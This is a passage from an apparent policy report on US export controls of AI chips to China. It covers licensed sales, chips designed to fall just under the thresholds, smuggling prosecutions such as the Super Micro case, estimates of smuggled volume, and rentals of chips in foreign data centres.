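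Far fewer chips have reached users in mainland China, mainly because Beijing has restricted imports. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that about ten companies had US clearance by May but none had received an H200. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the two companies received chips in August, but that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks enough electricity to run them.

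About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November, according to two Reuters sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, which suggests the mainland total was in the tens of thousands. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could import limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should use Chinese processors to run finished models.

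Nvidia's reported sales seem too low to account for a stockpile of 600,000 chips. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Even at $25,000 a chip, that revenue would cover fewer than 100,000. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that the figure covers Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, so some of the money may have come from other Hopper chips. Sales in the previous quarter were less than half that. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sold, intermediaries may have bought them elsewhere, or the estimate may be too high.

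American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the licensed chips stored in Hong Kong warehouses already count as exported to China. Nvidia can stop sending more, but Beijing now decides when Chinese companies may use the ones already there.

### Chips just under the thresholds

A company needs no licence for a chip that falls below the limits, and Nvidia has designed several products to do so. Besides the strictest control, BIS has a second tier for weaker data-centre chips. It covers those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's specifications for three chips show how closely it worked to these numbers:

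- The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9.
- The L20 has a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of about 3.1.
- The L2 has a density above 5, but its TPP is only about 1,540.

The H20 was the most useful of them. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) lists the H100 as 3.3 to 6.7 times faster than the H20 in the number formats used for AI. But the H20 kept a large amount of fast memory, which TPP does not measure, so it was well suited to running trained language models. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy it.

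Legally sold chips can also be used in forbidden ways. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that Tencent had trained a model on a cluster of H20s large enough to meet the US definition of a supercomputer. Such a cluster could break the end-use rules even though each chip was below the limits.

The L20 and L2 have mattered less so far, and the House Select Committee on the CCP described their sales as relatively limited in April 2026. A newer product may make this legal gap much larger. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If the card needs no licence, its TPP must be below 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. Three million cards would therefore supply at most about 900,000 H100-equivalents,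 roughly as much as all the H200s and MI325Xs that the Commerce Department approved. Graphics cards are harder to combine for training a large model, and these are orders rather than deliveries. Even so, orders this large show how a country could accumulate a lot of computing power despite a limit on each chip.

### Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies

The licence requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent took effect on 17 November 2023 and covers, for example, a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS raised doubts about the requirement by moving the text.

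Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* (2026) explains that BIS originally put the requirement among its end-user controls, and that in January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it did not say whether the older requirement for those chips still applied. The part covering second-tier chips had stayed among the end-user controls, so the law was clearer for them than for the most powerful chips.

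BIS answered a year later in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, which stated that the 2023 requirement had continued to apply and that exporters still needed licences. In June, BIS added in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement covered servers containing the chips. The guidance also let "bona fide operators of data centers", a term BIS did not define, keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice.

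If BIS is right about the law, any unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary during that year was a violation, and the failure was one of enforcement. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, treats the guidance as an admission that such sales happened. That goes further than the guidance itself, which mentions only questions from industry. Still, BIS would have had little reason to protect existing operators if it believed none of them held such chips.

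The number of chips Chinese subsidiaries bought is much less certain. "Hundreds of thousands" is possible but unproven. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) attributes the figure to one unnamed source in the South China Morning Post. Tom's Hardware also reports a 366% increase in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, and FDD cites a surge in orders from Southeast Asia. But American cloud companies and local firms were also building data centres there, and some of those rent capacity to Chinese customers without being owned by them. Licensing records cannot settle the question, because a sale without a licence leaves no application for Congress to publish.

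The November 2026 rule removes much of the doubt for new sales because it requires a licence for Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries even when the buyer has no Chinese parent.

### Companies owned by listed companies

Listed companies can also get around the Entity List by ordering through subsidiaries that BIS has not named. BIS tried to end this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own 50% or more of. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule adds stakes together, so it covers a firm if one listed company owns 30% and another owns 20%. It also applies down a chain of subsidiaries. But the rule counts only ownership, so a listed company could keep control through board seats or management rights while holding 49%.

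The rule was in force for about six weeks. In November 2025, BIS suspended it for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The United States had agreed to the suspension in return for China lifting restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

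The suspension probably matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence for those chips whether or not its parent is on the Entity List. For machines, parts and software that most Chinese companies can buy freely, a listing may be the only barrier.

The *STOP Shells Act* (2025), which two members of the House introduced two months before BIS issued its own rule, would write the 50% test into law. The Commerce Department could exempt individual companies on national security grounds but would have to notify Congress within two days and explain why. An administration could no longer suspend the whole rule as part of a trade deal. The bill would leave the 49% route open because it also counts only ownership.

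### Whether the United States should sell

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that American sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while bans push Chinese chipmakers to improve. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* quotes him as saying that shielding those companies from American competition "only strengthens them abroad." David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, made a similar argument. Much of this dependence comes from CUDA, the Nvidia software that most Chinese developers write their programs for. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite much of that code and may not return to Nvidia.

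In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman writes that when Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. He sees the same pattern in Huawei's sales of AI accelerators, which rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

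Huawei has grown, but its growth is weak evidence that American controls caused it. During those months Washington was offering H200s, and Beijing was keeping most of them out. Tang and Tran describe reports that China made some import approvals conditional on also buying Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before the 2022 controls. In January 2026, a vice chairman of its semiconductor industry association said that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better." The United States cannot make China dependent on American chips by offering to sell them if Beijing rations the purchases.

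Lost revenue is not yet a strong argument either. China's $2.4 billion was about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales that quarter, too little to affect the company's research budget much. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, but Nvidia could earn that only if the US and Chinese governments both allowed it.

Critics of the sales base their case on China's shortage of computing power. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls the lack of advanced chips the main thing preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI. Prices in China support the claim of a shortage. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. Khawam also cites Alibaba's top AI scientist, who gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading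 AI company within five years and named computing power as the main constraint.

The critics' estimate of how much the H200 would add now looks somewhat high. They compared the volume cap with an expected Chinese output of around 450,000 chips in 2026, but Huawei alone shipped more than that in six months. Some of Huawei's chips may be weaker models or contain TSMC-made dies. Even if China's own output is twice what analysts expected, another 879,000 H100-class chips would still be a very large addition.

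They also object that the sales use up scarce parts. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), Moolenaar wrote that Chinese firms had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia would have to build the rest with HBM that American customers also wanted. The committee later added that TSMC's packaging lines were full and that all three major HBM makers had warned of shortages. This argument applies mainly to newly built chips, since refusing to sell existing stock frees no memory for other products. The quantities are still large. Each H200 has six stacks of HBM, so 600,000 chips contain 3.6 million stacks, more than the lowest estimate of what China's CXMT will produce in 2026.

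Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that controls can achieve their aim, whichever side wins this argument. Its reasons are that smuggling is widespread, that developers can get more from the same hardware through better algorithms, and that countries benefit from using AI as well as from building the best model. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals.

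DeepSeek's success shows that a developer with fewer chips can come close to the leaders. More chips still help, because a company that has them can use the same efficient methods to train a larger model or serve more customers, and Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. DeepSeek is also an awkward example because the House committee alleges that it trained on restricted Nvidia chips. The evidence supports using export controls to slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but it gives little reason to expect that controls could stop them.

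### The AI OVERWATCH and SCALE Acts

Congress is considering two ways to limit these sales. One is the AI OVERWATCH Act, and the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 would treat the H200 and similar chips like major weapons. The administration would have to notify Congress 30 days before approving a licence. Congress could then block the sale by a joint resolution, though in practice it would need enough votes to override a veto. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, and none has stopped a sale.

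Other parts of that version would have more immediate effects. It would cancel existing licences and ban sales to China of any chip more powerful than the H200. It would also ban chips that reach the H200 tier and were first marketed after 1 January 2026, so that Nvidia could not design another product to fit just under the ban. Khawam notes that a chip as slow as the H20 would probably fall below the bill's limits on processing power but might still exceed its limits on memory bandwidth.

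Like the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act is set to be part of the annual defence bill but is not yet law. Eastland reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act would now block Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months.

Moolenaar's *SCALE Act* (2026) would replace fixed thresholds with a limit that follows China's progress. Each year the Commerce Department would identify the best AI chip China makes in quantity and refuse to license anything more than 10% better. A Chinese chip would count only if production could meet at least 25% of annual demand from China and the other countries covered. If no chip qualified, the department would refuse every application.

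The result would depend heavily on how officials estimated demand. If they treated the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to ship in six months as a full year's demand, Huawei would have to make 850,000 of a single model for it to qualify. Huawei reportedly hopes to make slightly fewer, 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, in 2026, so all American sales would stop. A lower estimate would let the 910C qualify, but the H200 would probably still be too powerful, since its TPP is more than 10% above the Huawei chip's.

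The SCALE Act would also limit the total computing power available to China and the other listed countries. Officials would normally refuse a licence that would bring the AI hardware available to them, including rented chips, above 5% of the amount in the United States. The limit would address the weakness that the RTX Pro orders expose, but only for chips that already need a licence or that the Commerce Department adds to the list.

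## Chips smuggled through third countries

Until BIS extended its licence rule to five transit countries in November 2026, exporters needed no licence to ship advanced AI servers to Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore if the buyer had no Chinese parent. Smugglers exploited this by declaring a buyer in Southeast Asia and forwarding the goods to China.

Court records show fairly well how this trade works, but its size is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has the most detailed estimate, puts it at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025.

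### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers made by Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the company's co-founder and a board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three worked with other brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls only "Company-1", to order servers in its own name. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

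Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The chips inside included Nvidia's H100 and H200 and the newer, more powerful B200.

Super Micro was supposed to establish who would use the servers before it sold them. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and Company-1's executives got past this check with false documents that named Company-1 as the end user. The same documents made the exports look like sales that needed no licence, so customs officers had little reason to stop them.

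Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew. They put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), but Liaw and Chang allegedly had the holds removed. If so, this was probably the most important failure in the case, because two managers with an interest in the sales were able to overrule staff who had identified the right customer.

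The audits should have exposed the scheme too, because Company-1 allegedly had far too little space to store or run what it was buying. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports an allegation that one auditor was being entertained elsewhere at Company-1's expense while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the servers. The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of machines that had already gone to China, which might have fooled even a diligent visitor.

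The US government inspected Company-1's purchases in December 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared for the visit by changing the labels and serial numbers on some of the same dummies, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers had reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, about seven months before the inspection. They also allege that most of Company-1's other orders ended up there, but they have not given a value for those.

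The identity of Company-1 and its customers is less certain. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed people who identified the firm as OBON, a Bangkok company at the centre of Thailand's national AI programme, and Alibaba as one of several final buyers. The indictment names neither company, and US authorities have not publicly accused either of wrongdoing (Quartz, 2026). Alibaba denies having any business relationship with OBON, Super Micro or the brokers, or ever using banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Nvidia told Reuters that it expects its partners to comply strictly at every level and that it would keep working with the government.

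Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Rubenfeld (2026) reports in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that Liaw's trial will not begin until March 2027, because a grand jury has subpoenaed Super Micro and Liaw's lawyer argued that the company's documents could help the defence. Sun's plea makes it hard to dispute that a scheme existed, but no court has decided what Liaw and Chang did.

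Super Micro is not a defendant and says the people involved deceived it. In August 2026 it announced that it had dismissed several employees after an internal investigation, according to Fortune (2026). Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that the country's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

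### Operation Gatekeeper

Courts have established more about a smaller scheme that ran through US warehouses, because its main buyer, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty. He and his company, Hao Global, admitted in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hao Global received over $50 million that came from China.

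The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from court papers. Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo, a computer company based in Beijing and North Carolina. He first ordered 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, for $10.8 million, or about $22,500 a chip if the boards were full. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, so the purchase looked like an ordinary domestic sale. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November 2024 a courier firm collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

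The second order was larger, at $55.6 million for 2,400 chips, and its real buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. This time Hsu told Lenovo that the chips were for an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo accepted the explanation, but BIS agents stopped the first part of the order in Atlanta in February 2025.

This stopped one shipment, but the network began using warehouses around New York. Workers there allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and sent the chips abroad as ordinary computer parts. Investigators found five such shipments. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, of directing the relabelling.

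A tip ended the scheme in May 2025. BIS sent an undercover agent to a warehouse in New Jersey and then removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them, and someone connected with Fortune Global offered the agent $1 million for their return. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese data-centre company, allegedly organised a team to inspect the goods before the payment. When three lorries came to collect the chips the next day, agents detained the shipment.

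The case shows that a headline value can be misleading. According to Epoch AI, the plea agreement indicates that only 1,776 of the scheme's roughly 7,000 chips reached China. The authorities stopped many of the others and seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, but they relied on an informant for the last and largest part of that success. Lenovo's checks had failed twice because the company relied on what Hsu told it about his customers.

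Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston. Prosecutors have not accused Lenovo of taking part, and the company blames Hsu's false paperwork. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether Lenovo should have done more to check its customer.

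Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", and that it does not support or repair restricted chips. The lack of support makes smuggled servers less useful, but many buyers evidently still want them. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, told The Wire China that schemes of this size probably could not supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that the most advanced AI needs. They could supply research institutes or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia says China has more than enough domestic chips for its armed forces.

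### Megaspeed

Unlike in the other two cases, nobody has shown that chips bought by Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud firm, reached China. The company grew out of a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The shipments contained at least 136,000 chips.

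Nvidia later catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites and counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, more than a third of the total. Most of them appear to be Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200. A gap that large is a good reason to investigate but does not show where the chips went. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not count.

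US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the following month. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. It also listed six related firms, including an Alibaba-owned Singapore company that had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary.

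Political pressure had grown suddenly that month. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on the day of the listing, and President Trump said the government had no evidence that he had broken the law. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised both the Commerce Department's delay and Nvidia's knowledge of its customer. Nvidia replied that it had formed a committee to oversee export controls.

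BIS will now normally refuse licences for sales to Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has questioned whether the listing covers foreign-made chips, because it lacks the footnote that usually extends a listing to them. BIS rejects this reading and says exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is illegal, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Singapore is conducting its own. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips.

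### Estimating the total

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be about a third of the AI computing power in the country, about 3% of the world's, and three times what China got from legal imports of the H20 before the April 2025 ban. The estimate counts only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

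Smuggled chips leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach Chinese users, usually through resellers. Epoch AI separately estimates the quantity leaving the supply chain and the quantity reaching Chinese users.

Epoch AI compiled a table of alleged chip diversions from indictments and news reports. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total. Epoch AI derived the Super Micro figure by converting the full $2.5 billion into chips. For Megaspeed, it assumed that all 50,000 missing chips were diverted.

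The model therefore discounts both. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It applies a further discount of about 20% for inaccurate reports. Finally, it divides by the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators have detected:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

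In a simplified version of this calculation, the total depends heavily on the last term, the share of smuggling that investigators have detected. Taking the middle of the ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed reduces the 282,000 to about 190,000, and the discount for inaccurate reports reduces it to about 150,000. If investigators have detected 25% of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. At 10% it is 1.5 million, and at 80% it is about 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity, gives similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

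There is little evidence for any particular detection rate. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, based partly on studies of tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), though chip smuggling may not resemble tax evasion much. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching one smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments. Its upper limit is 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote. A few large cases dominate the table, so another scheme the size of Super Micro's would change the estimate considerably, as would proof that Megaspeed had all its chips.

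A case from October 2026 illustrates how slow detection is. Prosecutors in California charged Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer company, with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that the alleged shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. One $7.6 million order was for 27 H100 servers. If all the servers cost about the same and held eight chips each, the total would be about 8,500 H100s. Epoch AI's table, published five months before the charges, does not include the case. The charges are unproven, and Nvidia responded that smuggling is a losing proposition and that its work with law enforcement has led to prosecutions.

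### Chips on sale in China

Epoch AI's other method starts with the Chinese black market, which is unusually easy to observe. Selling these chips is legal in China even when exporting them there breaks American law, so dealers advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock restricted chips. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

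Epoch AI's model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,500 chips each would account for about 112,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then adds chips that companies import without a dealer, which it estimates at around 18% of the total.

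It allows for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US ban on the H20 was in force. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips during those months and that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of that.

This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The result is sensitive to a few very large dealers because journalists can count shops more easily than check sales. Dealers may also exaggerate their stock, and two dealers may offer the same chips.

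The two ranges overlap substantially, which is some reassurance that neither is wildly wrong. But the combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million looks more precise than it is. Its lower end is higher than either method's because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, and a high draw from one tends to offset a low draw from the other. The averaging would be more convincing if the two methods had unrelated errors, but some of the same smugglers appear in both sets of evidence, and both methods depend on what reporters happened to find. A total below 290,000 seems more plausible than the combined range suggests, especially if Megaspeed's missing chips are found.

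### Earlier estimates

In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that smuggling was still fairly limited but expected it to grow. Grunewald and Tim Fist later estimated for CNAS that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk started from their figure to estimate smuggling in 2025. Epoch AI compares its results with both estimates. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

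| Quantity | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | CNAS and ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

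Epoch AI's chip counts are only 24–30% higher than the earlier ones, but its estimates of computing power are over 50% higher in both years. The rest of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s. CNAS assumed about 67%, with more of the older, slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half were B200s or B300s, each worth more than two H100s. The evidence favours Epoch AI here. Prosecutors allege that B200s were among the diverted Super Micro servers, and the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the black market.

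The three estimates support one another less than their similarity suggests, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took the method and several assumptions for its model of the Chinese market from CNAS. ChinaTalk's range for 2025 also looks too narrow, given that the upper end of the CNAS range for 2024 is 45 times the lower end.

### Trade and procurement records

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade through public records, instead searched Southeast Asian trade data for individual transactions. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Their value was roughly 0.5% of the sales in the Super Micro indictment. The shipments are evidence of smaller routes that the big prosecutions do not cover, including routes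 through two countries that seldom feature in those cases. They are a poor guide to the overall volume of smuggling, because C4ADS could count only shipments whose records explicitly mentioned the chips.

C4ADS also searched Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the relevant credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are far too few to train a leading AI model, but enough for the smaller simulations that Heim described. The purchases also weaken Nvidia's argument that Chinese military users don't need American chips, since institutions linked to the defence industry were still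 buying them.

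## Chips rented in data centres abroad

A company can train a model by renting chips in a foreign data centre, sending its code and training data over the internet, and downloading the finished model weights. The chips stay where the exporter said they would go, so this isn't smuggling. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) described such rentals as perfectly legal under US law at the time. BIS restricted them six months later.

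### Why shipping controls missed rented chips

A customer who rents chips in a data centre receives nothing that export law regulates, as BIS's earlier advice recognised. The 2023 headquarters test made little practical difference, because a local firm with no Chinese parent could buy H100s and rent them to a Chinese company's subsidiary.

In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Lennart Heim said that AI chips, unlike missiles, can be used by someone who doesn't physically have them. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, need a chip on site. But Tan considers rented computing power more than sufficient for training leading models, analysing intelligence and meeting most commercial needs.

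Checking a chip's location does not help much either. It can expose a smuggled chip, but a rented chip is in its declared data centre. CNAS (2026) concluded that even with workable location checks, it is virtually impossible to keep prohibited users from using chips through the cloud.

### How much Chinese companies rent

The largest reported deal involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP cited reports that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani had before. The committee also cited a report that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres, but did not say how many chips it was using.

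Tan describes two more deals. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. A B200 has a little over twice the computing power of an H100, so the ByteDance, Tencent and INF Tech deals come to roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, but the total covers only three customers.

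The total is much less certain. The Korea Times cites an S&P Global finding that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. This shows how much the local industry depends on Chinese customers, but not how many chips they rent, because data centres also store files and run ordinary websites. Some lease only space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers, and a Chinese company that bought advanced servers for such a space would have needed a licence. The figure also excludes Indonesia, Thailand, Japan and the rest of Malaysia.

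Contracts are private, and most of what outsiders know comes from press reports about a few large deals. Some of those reports describe planned chips rather than chips in use. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years, according to Tan, so their use of it would probably have kept growing without a new rule.

### The licence for large rentals

The November 2026 rule restricts rentals through licences for chip exports. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The restricted countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, which includes China, and the usual headquarters test determines which companies count as being from them. The rule applies even in allied countries,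 and WilmerHale notes that it has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips to which these customers have access. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the number at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent with the B200, and about 214 B300s would be enough. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s would be about 100 times the threshold, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells about seven times. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, since the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

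An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several of its buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites that share workloads or resources as a single pool. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that a digital link is enough, even without a physical connection.

BIS also considers whom the direct customer serves. A licence may be needed if a data centre rents chips to a Singapore firm that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Holland & Knight expects suppliers to have to do more checks as a result, because they must ask what their customers' customers do.

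### What suppliers and operators must check

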